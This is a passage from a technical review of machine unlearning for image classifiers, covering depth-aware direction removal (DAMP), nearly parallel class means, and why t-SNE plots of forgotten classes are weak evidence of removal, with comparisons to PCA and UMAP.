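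### Short embeddings still have a direction

Pulling embeddings toward the origin can remove even less information than a projection, because it may leave their directions unchanged. If so, dividing each embedding by its length undoes the shrinking, and the original head can classify the images correctly again. Before this rescaling, an embedding's short length itself suggests that the image belongs to the forgotten class.

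Training rarely shrinks embeddings this uniformly, and it may also scramble their directions. Whether it does has to be measured. CKA calculated on the forget images alone can't detect the shrinking. Le and colleagues prove that multiplying all the embeddings by the same number leaves the score at exactly 1. They consider this an advantage because retraining can change the overall scale by chance.

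POUR's projection is safer here because it deletes the class's direction, and restoring the embedding's length doesn't bring it back. In the Gaussian model, only random variation within the class remains. In 512 dimensions, this variation is almost perpendicular to every retained mean, so even at unit length a forgotten image would stand out because it resembles none of the retained classes.

### Nearly parallel means

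A simplex describes class means measured from their overall average, and the raw means can look very different. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to sort celebrity photographs into young women, young men, old women and old men, and tried to make it forget the young women. In one CLIP model, the average embedding of the young women had a cosine of 0.929 with the average of everyone else, an angle of only 22 degrees.

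This is a problem for any method that deletes the forgotten class's average direction, as POUR does when there is no head. The cosine between that direction and the retained average is 0.929, so the deletion also removes 0.929², or 86%, of the retained average's squared length. Subtracting the overall average from every embedding first would avoid much of this damage.

Haruna and colleagues instead deleted the direction that runs from the retained average to the forgotten average, from both the image embeddings and the text prompts. If the two averages have equal length, this rotates each average by only about 11 degrees. Accuracy on young women fell from 98.8% to 64.3%, and average accuracy on the other three groups fell from 54.5% to 33.1%.

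They attribute the incomplete forgetting to the small angle and cite *LEACE* for the claim that exact linear erasure requires perpendicular averages. The *LEACE* theorem has no such condition, because deleting the difference between two averages makes them equal at any angle. The tetrahedron gives a better explanation. CLIP was choosing among four groups, and making two groups' averages equal doesn't prevent a four-way classifier from picking out one of those two groups.

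Haruna and colleagues also tried subtracting more than the whole component along the chosen direction. Forgetting was strongest when they subtracted exactly the whole component, and subtracting more partly restored the original arrangement. Subtracting twice the component reflects every embedding. If the prompts are reflected in the same way, every cosine between an image and a prompt equals its original value.

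### Earlier layers

Even if the final embedding holds no information about a class, earlier layers may still hold some, because information can be lost from one layer to the next. Someone with access to the network can attach a new classifier to an earlier layer to look for it. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this limitation of their method, which is meant only for cases where users can access just the output of the added map.

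*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) proposes measuring the remaining information directly, by estimating the mutual information between the label and the activations at every layer. Some information is expected to remain in the early layers, because they respond to features such as edges and textures, which many classes share. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared layers with CKA and found that both unlearning and retraining mainly changed the higher layers and left the early ones largely stable. An unlearned model can therefore match a retrained one while its early layers still hold information about the class, though that information could help someone recover the ability to recognise it.

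Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, respond by editing the network at several depths. Their method, DAMP, divides a network into five stages and works as follows:

1. Average each class's activations at the end of every stage.
2. Subtract from the forgotten class's average the part that a weighted sum of the retained averages can reproduce. What remains, scaled to length one, is the forget direction q.
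3. Make the next layer less sensitive to that direction by changing its weight matrix W to W(I − α·qqᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

The edit multiplies the layer's response along q by 1 − α. The strength α is (2a − 1) · stage/5, where a is the accuracy of a linear classifier that separates forgotten from retained images at that stage. Later stages therefore get stronger edits. Because q is perpendicular to every retained average, the layer's response to those averages doesn't change. Making q perpendicular also helps when averages are nearly parallel. With a cosine of 0.929, q would use only the part of the forgotten average that is perpendicular to the retained one, which has 37% of the forgotten average's length.

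Most of these edits weaken the direction without deleting it. At the second stage, with a probe accuracy of 90%, α is 0.32, so the next layer keeps 68% of its response. A later change could scale that response back up. Complete deletion requires α = 1, which the formula gives only at the last stage with a perfect probe. In some experiments, Hatami and colleagues also raised α by hand. For a transformer on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset, they added 3.0 to every value. By their formula, this multiplies the response along q by a number between −2 and −3, which reverses and amplifies the response instead of removing it.

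Complete deletion can still leave the class at a point separate from the retained classes. In the original tetrahedron, DAMP would have nothing to remove, because the forgotten mean is exactly minus the sum of the others. Real activations have a nonzero overall average, and we can model this by adding the same vector to all four means, with length one and perpendicular to the tetrahedron. A full-strength edit then puts the forgotten mean, as the next layer responds to it, at 0.6 times the average of the retained means. Its coordinate along the added vector is 0.6, compared with 1 for every retained class, so a two-way linear classifier can separate them.

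#### Results

DAMP reduced forget accuracy to zero in all the main comparisons, usually at little cost to the other classes. These are the results for a ResNet-18 that forgot a single class, averaged over five choices of class:

| Accuracy on retained classes (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.8 | 59.7 | 53.4 |
| Retrained model | 86.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
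| Output masking | 86.8 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| DAMP | 86.2 | 59.3 | 52.8 |

Output masking does slightly better than DAMP, even though it only blocks the forgotten class's score and changes nothing inside the network. The table therefore shows that DAMP loses little accuracy, but it doesn't show that DAMP removes any information. The loss was much larger when a small five-layer network forgot ten classes of Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy on the other classes fell from 54.8% to 34.7%.

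Hatami and colleagues test the inner layers by measuring selectivity, which is the drop in a linear classifier's ability to separate forgotten from retained images, minus the drop in a classifier's accuracy at sorting the retained images into their classes. When the small network forgot cats and dogs, DAMP scored higher than seven other methods and closer to the retrained model. Selectivity is more relevant than forget accuracy, but it still only tests whether a classifier can separate two groups, forgotten and retained. The tetrahedron example shows how a class can go undetected by such a classifier and still be identified by one with more outputs.

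DAMP also did well when the same network forgot nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. Accuracy on all the classes forgotten so far never rose above 0.1%. With random relabelling, accuracy on each newly forgotten class fell to zero, but accuracy on earlier ones rose again, and by the ninth round accuracy on all the forgotten classes was 78%. Output masking kept accuracy on the forgotten classes at zero throughout, again without changing the network.

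Finally, Hatami and colleagues compared a forgotten class with one the network had never seen. The retained classes were deer, dogs, horses and ships, the forgotten class was frogs, and the new class was trucks. They argue that a network that has forgotten frogs should treat frogs and trucks similarly, though not identically, because it may keep simple visual features that it learned from frogs but couldn't have learned from trucks. They report that DAMP's arrangement of the classes was closer to the retrained model's than several other methods' arrangements were. They made the comparison with trucks using a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing of the embeddings, and gave no numerical score. They treat the plot as "only a qualitative diagnostic" because t-SNE doesn't faithfully preserve the overall geometry.

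## What do t-SNE plots of forgotten classes show?

Papers on unlearning often show their results with t-SNE, which draws each image as a dot and tries to keep near neighbours together. A typical figure has one plot from before unlearning and one from after, with the forgotten class in its own colour.

### How t-SNE places the dots

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton describe the method, which works like this:

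1. For each embedding xᵢ, convert its distances to all the others into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability p(j|i) is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over every other embedding. Close neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none.
2. Choose the width σᵢ separately for each embedding, so that all of them have the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. An embedding with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. The user picks the value, usually between 5 and 50.
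3. Combine the two directions into one value per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of embeddings.
4. Place one dot yᵢ on the page for each embedding, at random and close to the centre. The similarity qᵢⱼ of two dots is 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all pairs.
5. Move the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero when the two sets of similarities match. A pair of dots moves together if its p is larger than its q, and apart if it is smaller.

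The formula in step 4 falls off much more slowly with distance than the one in step 1. This is called a heavy tail, and the "t" in t-SNE refers to the Student t-distribution, which has one. For two dots to be a hundredth as similar as dots in the same place, they would have to be 2.1 units apart with a bell curve, exp(−d²), but about 10 units apart with the heavy tail. Moderately distant points therefore end up far apart on the page, which leaves room for gaps between clusters.

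Van der Maaten and Hinton added the heavy tail because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. They also multiplied every p by 4 for the first 50 of their 1,000 steps, which encourages tight, widely separated clusters. Some of the white space in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the algorithm.

t-SNE can preserve neighbours well. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a version for large datasets to plot 6,000 handwritten digits, then gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour in the plot. This mislabelled 5.13% of the digits, compared with 5.75% when they used the nearest neighbour among the original images.

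### What the picture leaves out

The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning. The divergence depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the plot doesn't change how well it fits the data. Class labels determine the colours of the dots but don't affect the layout.

The plot also has no fixed scale. If every embedding shrinks to a thousandth of its length, step 2 makes every σᵢ a thousand times smaller and the probabilities stay the same. Nearly the same happens when a single class contracts. Suppose unlearning shrinks the spread of a thousand forget-class embeddings to a hundredth of its original size and leaves them far from the other classes. Each one still has the same neighbours at the same relative distances, so the cluster looks about as large as before.

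*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates this with two clusters that come out about the same size, although one is ten times as spread out as the other. Another example, which resembles one-point contraction to the origin, has a tight group of points at the centre of a group 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 30, the plot correctly places the tight group inside the loose one but greatly exaggerates the tight group's size. At a perplexity of 50, the loose group appears as a ring.

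Distances between clusters are unreliable too. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another, low perplexities made all three look equally distant. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well with 50 points per cluster, but no perplexity they tried did so with 200. In a collapsed ten-class network, the class means are all equally far from each other. A plane can't show this, so some classes will look like close neighbours when they aren't.

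Finally, positions in separate plots are not comparable, because each run starts from a random layout and can settle into a different arrangement, even with the same data. Most of Wattenberg and colleagues' examples kept the same overall shape from run to run, but a knotted loop plotted at a perplexity of 2 came out as a circle in two runs and as three different broken shapes in the others. A before-and-after figure also plots two different sets of embeddings. If the forgotten class is at the top left before unlearning and at the bottom right afterwards, that is not evidence that it moved in embedding space.

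Readers can still check whether the forgotten images are mostly near each other, near another class or spread among several, but even that can depend on the perplexity. In one plot, 500 points of random noise appeared to form dramatic clusters when the perplexity was 2. None of the four unlearning papers discussed next states the perplexity of its plots.

### A partly scattered cluster

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (Pathak and Das, 2026) describes GPPU, a method similar to POUR. GPPU replaces each embedding with a weighted average of itself and its nearest neighbours, then takes the average direction g of the forgotten class. It trains the last layers of the network to reduce (f·g)² for every forget embedding f, with a classification loss on the retain set. The forget loss is zero for any embedding perpendicular to g, so it doesn't push the class to spread out.

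Pathak and Das plot CIFAR-10 test images before and after a ResNet-18 forgot aeroplanes, using embeddings from just before the head. The aeroplanes start as a compact cluster. Afterwards they are more spread out and partly overlap with some of the other vehicles. Pathak and Das call this a "realistic, partially dispersed halo" because other unlearning experiments often produce the same pattern. They don't plot a retrained model, so we can't tell whether one would have a halo too.

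Pathak and Das also report the silhouette score, calculated on the embeddings themselves. It compares each image's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class, and ranges from −1 to 1. The overall score for the ten classes fell from 0.301 to 0.246. They attribute the drop mainly to the aeroplanes, but don't give a score for each class. Aeroplanes are a tenth of the test images, so if the other classes' scores didn't change, the aeroplanes' score must have fallen by about 0.55. The overall drop would be the same if every class's score had fallen by about 0.055.

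They also found that, after unlearning, the average aeroplane embedding was farther from the average embedding of most other classes. The distance to ships grew by 24%, and the distances to automobiles and trucks grew by 9–11%, even though the aeroplane images seem to overlap with these vehicles in the plot. Both can be true if the aeroplane embeddings became more spread out, or if embeddings in general became longer, but the plot can't show which happened.

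Pathak and Das rely on a linear probe to support their claim that the class is no longer readable. The probe's accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 95% to 10%.

### Ten images in an intact cluster

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, look for a very different plot. Their method, SURE, trains a small classifier to distinguish the embeddings of forget images from those of images the model never trained on, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

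The paper's figure covers the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with separate plots for the original model, a retrained model and each unlearning method. The forget set is just ten images from one class, shown as red dots, and the rest of that class is cyan. The caption refers only to the "embedding space", but elsewhere in the paper the embeddings come from the ResNet-18 encoder, just before the head.

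The retrained model was still trained on 4,990 images of the class, so it should have a cluster for that class, and most of the ten images should fall in or near it. A method that scattered the class would therefore have failed. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues find that the two most effective methods, SURE followed by one that removes weights from the network, produce plots that closely resemble the retrained model's.

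Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also use the plots to support a claim about privacy. They list among their contributions that SURE is less vulnerable to attacks on the embeddings, and say that t-SNE plots illustrate this. The attacks are meant to reveal which images the model was trained on. In one of them, a nearest-neighbour classifier is trained to tell the ten forgotten images from test images. The plots contain no test images, so they don't show the comparison that this attack depends on. The evidence for the claim comes from a separate experiment, in which the attacks' accuracy on SURE was the closest to their accuracy on the retrained model.

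### A merger with trucks

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) study the removal of a whole class and also use the retrained model as their standard. This is the paper on output reweighting cited earlier, under a new title. They plot a ResNet-18's embeddings of CIFAR-10 test images but don't say which layer the embeddings come from. In the original model, all ten classes form separate clusters. In a model retrained without automobiles, the automobile images mix with the truck images.

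Their own method, TREW, is designed to produce this result. It trains the model to give each forget image the original model's probabilities for the other classes, adjusted to favour the classes most similar to the forgotten one. In the plot for TREW, the automobiles also merge with the trucks. Most of the appendix's plots for older methods look different. In some, the automobiles keep their own cluster, and in one they scatter over several regions. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count both as failures, although scattering is close to what Pathak and Das count as success.

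To back up the plots, they train a simple classifier for each model to recognise trucks among the retained test images, using only the head's score for the truck class. They then count how many automobiles the classifier accepts as trucks.

| Model | Automobiles in the plot | Automobiles accepted as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Merged with trucks | 90.1% |
| TREW | Merged with trucks | 83.6% |
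| Further training on the retain set | Partly merged | 76.7% |
| SCAR | Partly merged | 56.1% |
| L2UL | Scattered | 24.0% |
| L1-sparse | Separate cluster | 11.0% |
| SalUn | Separate cluster | 6.5% |

The plots closely match the measurement. The measured value for retraining is an average over three models with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the merger with trucks isn't an accident of one training run or one t-SNE layout.

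A second example, from CIFAR-100, shows how the choice of classes can affect a plot. The retrained model had never seen beavers, and its plot shows them mixed with shrews. To keep the plot readable, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues included only shrews and the dataset's first eight classes, which are apples, aquarium fish, babies, bears, beavers, beds, bees and beetles. Step 1 of t-SNE chooses each image's neighbours from the images plotted, so the beavers had to end up near one of these other classes and could not end up near otters, for example, which were left out. The measurement is again better evidence because it covered all the retained classes, and shrews were the closest match.

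### A cluster that survives retraining

Yu, Zeng and colleagues find the opposite in their retrained model in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026). They study vertical federated learning, in which several organisations each hold part of the data about every example. Each organisation runs its part through its own encoder and sends the embeddings to the organisation that holds the labels. In this study, two encoders each process half of an image.

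Their main figure plots embeddings from these encoders for chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, with the forgotten class in red and the others in blue. It shows a retrained model and three unlearning methods but not the original model, and the paper doesn't state whether the X-rays come from the training or the test data. In the retrained model, the forgotten class still forms a clearly separate cluster. Yu and colleagues conclude that encoders trained on other classes naturally learn features that also separate this one.

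The plot for *Boundary Unlearning*, the shadow-class method, looks almost the same. By the standard of the previous two papers, that would be a success. Yu and colleagues call it an illusion of forgetting, because a linear probe separated the forgotten class from the rest with 94.7% accuracy after *Boundary Unlearning* and 79.2% after retraining. They also measured the squared distance between the average forgotten and retained embeddings, divided by the spread of the two groups. This ratio was 0.115 for *Boundary Unlearning* and 0.031 for the retrained model. A t-SNE plot may not show such a difference, because it doesn't preserve distances between clusters.

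Further training on the retain set also left the cluster in place, and the resulting model still classified 92% of the X-rays from the forgotten class correctly. So a separate red cluster appeared whether the model had never been trained on the class, could no longer classify it, or had forgotten almost nothing.

Only the method that Yu and colleagues label "Target" produced a scattered plot, and it scattered all the classes. Accuracy on the retained classes dropped to 34%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. The probe also did worse than on the retrained model, at 69.9%, but only because the method had damaged the embeddings in general. A plot of the forgotten class alone could have looked like successful forgetting.

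Yu and colleagues describe similar patterns on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the merger of automobiles and trucks. They may have removed a different class, or encoders that see half an image may learn different features. The colours could also matter, because with every retained class in blue, a group of automobiles at the edge of the trucks would look like a separate red cluster. A plot with ten colours would show how close that group was to the trucks.

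### The expected picture

The four papers differ in what they plot and in what they look for:

| Source | Images plotted | Original model shown | Retrained model shown | Picture of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and Das | CIFAR-10, test | Yes | No | Partly scattered cluster |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | CIFAR-10, training | Yes | Yes | Forgotten images placed as in the retrained model |
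| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | CIFAR-10, test | Yes | Yes | Merger with a similar class |
| Yu and colleagues | COVID-19 X-rays, not stated which | No | Yes | None, since the probe decides |

*Compositional Concepts Erasing*, described earlier, treats a distinct new cluster as another sign of success. Almost any plot would therefore count as success in some paper, so readers can't judge a plot until someone has stated what it should look like.

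If the aim is to match a model that never saw the class, the unlearned model's plot should resemble a retrained model's plot made from the same images, layer and settings. It is better to compare against several retrained models, since both retraining and t-SNE involve chance. The expected plot also depends on the class. Automobiles have an obvious substitute in trucks, but when a model unlearned willow trees with TREW, it labelled 25% of them as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oaks. A class like that should not be expected to merge with a single neighbour.

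If the aim is to make a person unrecognisable, a surviving cluster is a failure even when the retrained model has one too. The expected plot also depends on the method, since one-point contraction should produce a compact group and the target frame of Öztürk and colleagues should produce a scattered one. In either case, the expected plot would show only that the training loss had its intended effect.

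## Why is a moved cluster weak proof of removal?

Even when a t-SNE plot looks as expected, the embeddings may not be arranged the way it shows. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that strongly clustered and barely clustered data can give the same plot, that nearly identical datasets can give very different plots, and that no t-SNE plot can show how far an extreme outlier lies from the rest of the data. It also finds that adding one point near the middle of a dataset can make its clusters disappear from the plot.

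### Different data, same plot

The first two results follow because adding the same amount C to every squared distance between embeddings doesn't change a t-SNE plot. t-SNE uses the embeddings only to calculate the probabilities p(j|i), each of which is one exponential, exp(−d²/2σ²) for a distance d, divided by a sum of such exponentials. Adding C multiplies every exponential by exp(−C/2σ²), and this factor cancels in the division. The probabilities stay the same, so the same σ still gives the chosen perplexity.

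With enough dimensions, it is always possible to add the same positive constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points. If each point moves √(C/2) along a new axis of its own, any two points then differ by √(C/2) on two new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Suppose the squared distance is 0.2 between any two images of the same class and 2 between images of different classes. An image's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other images in its class and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other class. The score uses unsquared distances, so we first take the square roots of 0.2 and 2.

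| | Original data | After adding 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| Squared distance between classes | 2 | 22 |
| a | 0.447 | 4.494 |
| b | 1.414 | 4.690 |
| Silhouette score | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The classes go from well separated to barely separated, and the plot is the same.

The difference is easier to see in cosines. For embeddings of length one, the original squared distances correspond to a cosine of 0.9 within a class and 0 between classes. Rescaling doesn't affect t-SNE either, so we can divide the shifted squared distances by 11 to get back to length one. The cosine between classes is still 0, but the cosine within a class falls to 0.08. About 3% of random pairs of directions in 512 dimensions have a higher cosine than that. A face-recognition system would judge two photographs with a cosine of 0.9 to be the same person, and two with a cosine of 0.08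 to be different people.

Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset with known clusters and any chosen fraction, there is another dataset whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the real one. The impostor keeps the order of each cell's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, but makes the differences in distance much smaller.

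Embeddings with a few hundred dimensions don't have a spare axis for every image, but random noise has nearly the same effect. Independent noise with variance s² in each of D coordinates adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues plotted two clusters and increased the dimensions from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more alike but the plot hardly changed. They note that this can be useful because it filters out noise. But it also makes the plot a poor measure of how much of a cluster unlearning has removed, since the cluster can become much weaker without looking any different.

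### Similar data, different plots

We can take two datasets with completely different plots, add a very large constant to all the squared distances in each, and shrink both to the same overall size. Every point in each dataset is then almost equally far from every other, so the two datasets are nearly identical, but each still has its old plot. Bergam and colleagues conclude that any two plots t-SNE can produce can also come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. To demonstrate this, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got strikingly different plots, depending on how they chose the changes.

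Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that if all the distances are exactly equal, the t-SNE layout with the lowest loss puts every dot in the same place. They prove nearly the same for large numbers of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, provided σ is the same fixed number for every point. Real software adjusts σ to the perplexity and may settle on a layout that doesn't have the lowest loss.

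### Outliers and central points

To measure how isolated a dot is, Bergam and colleagues take the width of the empty strip between it and all the other dots, then divide by the largest distance between any two of the others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). They prove that in a large t-SNE plot this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however far the original point was from the rest. In their experiments it was rarely above 0.2.

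The limit comes from how t-SNE calculates similarities. An outlier's probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1, like any other point's, so its total similarity to the rest of the data never falls below 1/(2n). A dot very far from the others on the page would have a much lower total, so t-SNE places it closer to them. In a plot of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while principal component analysis (PCA) kept most of them apart.

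A point in the middle can instead hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot. This also happened with 5,000 points.

In so many dimensions, the points are at nearly the same squared distance, S, from each other. The mean is at a squared distance of only about S/2 from each of them, so it becomes nearly every point's nearest neighbour. If the 400 points were exactly equidistant, a perplexity of 30 would give the central point about 55% of each point's probability and leave 45% for the other 399. σ has to be large to spread that 45% widely enough, and then the small differences in distance that define the clusters have little effect on the probabilities.

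The corresponding theorem covers only a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its probability to its nearest neighbour. At that setting, adding the mean makes an unclustered dataset indistinguishable from one with a silhouette score of 0.42.

### What this implies for unlearned models

These experiments didn't involve unlearning, so applying their results to it is an inference. The instability matters most for methods that spread images out. Random unit vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they are almost the same distance apart, with squared distances of about 2 ± 0.09. The target frame of Öztürk and colleagues is meant to produce this arrangement, and dispersion comes close to it. Two plots of such images could look very different even if the embeddings had hardly changed. But the theorem shows only that small changes can have this effect, not that the ordinary randomness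 of training does.

Images that are only weakly similar to one another could also look like a cluster. In Zakharov's experiment, images of a forgotten person had an average cosine of about 0.09 with one another after dispersion. In the two-class example above, a cosine of 0.08 gave the same plot as 0.9. Real cosines vary from pair to pair, which would blur the cluster, but a plot could easily understate how far these images had moved apart.

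The limit on outliers matters when there are only a few forgotten images, or when each has its own target. An image far from every class might appear at the edge of one class and seem to have merged with it. Measuring the image's distance from the class means would show that it had not merged.

Forgotten images sent to the origin may act like the added central point. Suppose the retained embeddings have length one. Each is then at a squared distance of 1 from the origin, and two images of the same retained class with cosine c are at a squared distance of 2(1 − c). If c is below 0.5, a retained image is closer to the forgotten images than to the other images of its own class. The plot may then show the retained classes breaking up, even if unlearning did not affect their embeddings. Fully collapsed classes are much tighter than this, so the risk is greater for classes that the network separates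 poorly.

### Directions that a plot leaves out

Even a plot that kept every image's neighbours could hide a difference that a classifier would find. Suppose the forgotten images and an equal number of retained images form two round clouds in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their centres differ only along one direction, where they are 3 apart. A linear classifier that uses this direction is right 93% of the time. But the gap raises the average squared distance between two images from different clouds only from 1,024 to 1,033. With 1,000 images in each cloud, about 60% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours would come from its own cloud, compared with 50% by chance. A plot based on these neighbours could easily make the clouds look thoroughly mixed.

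Flat plots can't preserve all the neighbours. Li and Mossel prove that any two-dimensional map of unit vectors in random directions puts almost every point very close to one that was originally far from it. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show that for almost all networks of n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours farther away grows at least in proportion to log n. It typically still grows with n when the network has clear clusters. They conclude that any two-dimensional plot of such data must misrepresent some neighbours. Their proofs are about random networks, so they don't establish how many neighbours would be wrong in a plot of a particular model's embeddings.

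### When clusters do appear

There are also theorems in t-SNE's favour. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove that round, well-separated clusters do show up. Their conditions use a number b for each cluster and one number γ for the whole dataset:

- **Round:** No two points in a cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
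- **Well separated:** Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

If there are also few enough clusters and none is too small, then with at least 99% probability, every dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own.

Both versions of the two-class example meet the two conditions. With 10,000 images, log n is 9.2. Adding 20 to both squared distances makes their ratio 22/20.2, or 1.089, which is large enough for γ = 0.009. So the guarantee doesn't mean that a visible cluster is strongly separated.

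Arora and colleagues also prove a theorem for a case that resembles contraction to the origin. The data form two round groups with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. They prove that the tighter group will be visible almost in full, but give no guarantee for the wider one.

The proofs behind the guarantees cover only the opening phase of t-SNE, when it multiplies every p by a constant. They also require that constant to increase with the number of points, while common software uses about 12, then drops it and keeps running. Li and Mossel found in their own examples that the layout changes considerably after the opening phase.

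#### Counterexamples

*t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five real datasets with clusters that t-SNE doesn't show, including radar scans of a forest and measurements of a million cells. In each dataset, most high similarities are between points in the same cluster, but the plot looks like a single ball or a diamond full of small fragments.

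Yang and colleagues tried to fix the plots for the three smallest datasets. Perplexities from 10 to 150 didn't help, and neither did two other optimisation algorithms, although these usually reached a lower loss. A different visualisation method showed the clusters, but its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. This suggests that the problem is t-SNE's loss function rather than poor optimisation.

They also checked the conditions of Arora and colleagues on seven datasets, two of which are standard benchmarks for t-SNE. The separation condition failed on all seven for every value of γ, so the conditions are sufficient for a good plot but not necessary.

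Collapsed classes are fairly close to the round, equal clusters in the theorem, so t-SNE should usually show the retained classes well. The forgotten class is the most likely to violate the theorem's conditions, because unlearning may stretch or scatter it.

A class that appears in several pieces in a t-SNE plot may also still be one group. In *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) work out what the t-SNE loss becomes as the number of points grows. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional data and a one-dimensional plot, only one smooth layout has the lowest loss, but infinitely many layouts that cut the data into pieces do equally well. Calder and colleagues connect this with the seemingly arbitrary cuts that people often see in t-SNE plots.

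#### Surviving and missing clusters

A surviving cluster is stronger evidence that removal failed than a missing cluster is that it worked. If many forgotten images still sit together and apart from the rest, the positions of the dots reveal the label. t-SNE computes those positions from the embeddings without using the labels, so by the data processing inequality the embeddings must reveal the label too. The separation in the embeddings may be slight, as the example with the added constant shows, but the class is still identifiable to some degree. When the aim is to match a retrained model, a surviving cluster is a failure only if the retrained model's embeddings reveal less about the label.

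A missing cluster doesn't show that the information about the class is gone. The embeddings may have lost it, but the class may also be stretched, hidden by central points, or separated along a direction that has little effect on distances.

### PCA and UMAP

PCA shares few of these problems. A PCA plot is a linear projection onto the first two principal components, so two groups that are separate in the plot are also separate in the full space. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, PCA roughly preserved how far away outliers were, and the added central point had little effect on it.

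But PCA often hides clusters that t-SNE shows. The means of ten collapsed classes vary equally in nine directions, so two directions show only 2/9 (22%) of the variation between them. Li and Mossel plotted ten clusters in this arrangement as an example of data where t-SNE succeeds and PCA fails. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn that groups that overlap in the first two components may be completely separate in later ones. In their example with human genetic data, the first two components accounted for 5.8% of the variation.

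Many people use PCA to reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions before running t-SNE. After this step, adding a constant to the squared distances can change the plot. Even so, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also tries to keep neighbours together and has similar problems. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP produced much the same clusters for the real cell data and the impostor, but in different positions. It was also very unstable when all the distances were nearly equal. A single central point did less damage than with t-SNE, but several could change the clusters a lot. UMAP hid outliers too, often placing them deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) offers no guarantee that UMAP plots are faithful and advises readers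 to check by experiment whatever the plots seem to show.

### Making a plot informative

de Bodt and colleagues defend these plots as a way to explore data, much like a microscope. A plot can reveal things nobody thought to test for, such as duplicated or mislabelled examples. In unlearning, it might show that a few forgotten images stayed where they were or that a retained class has split. The review's advice is to treat such a pattern as a hypothesis and test it separately on the original data.

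A before-and-after comparison is easier to read if t-SNE lays out both sets of embeddings in a single run, because positions from separate runs aren't comparable. This works when unlearning starts from the original model, so that the old and new embeddings share the same coordinates. If the two sets end up in separate areas, unlearning has shifted the retained classes as well. A retrained model's embeddings would probably separate from the others in a joint run just because that model has its own coordinates, so they need a separate plot next to the unlearned model's.

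Repeating the plot with several random starts and perplexities shows which features are stable. If a class breaks into pieces in only some runs, the break is probably an artefact. Perplexity should also suit the size of the forget set. Arora and colleagues suggest setting it to roughly the number of points expected in a cluster. With a perplexity of 30, a group of ten images can't appear fully isolated, because each image has only nine others from its group and the rest of its neighbours must come from outside it. The same problem affects any plot of a small forget set, such as a single person's photographs.

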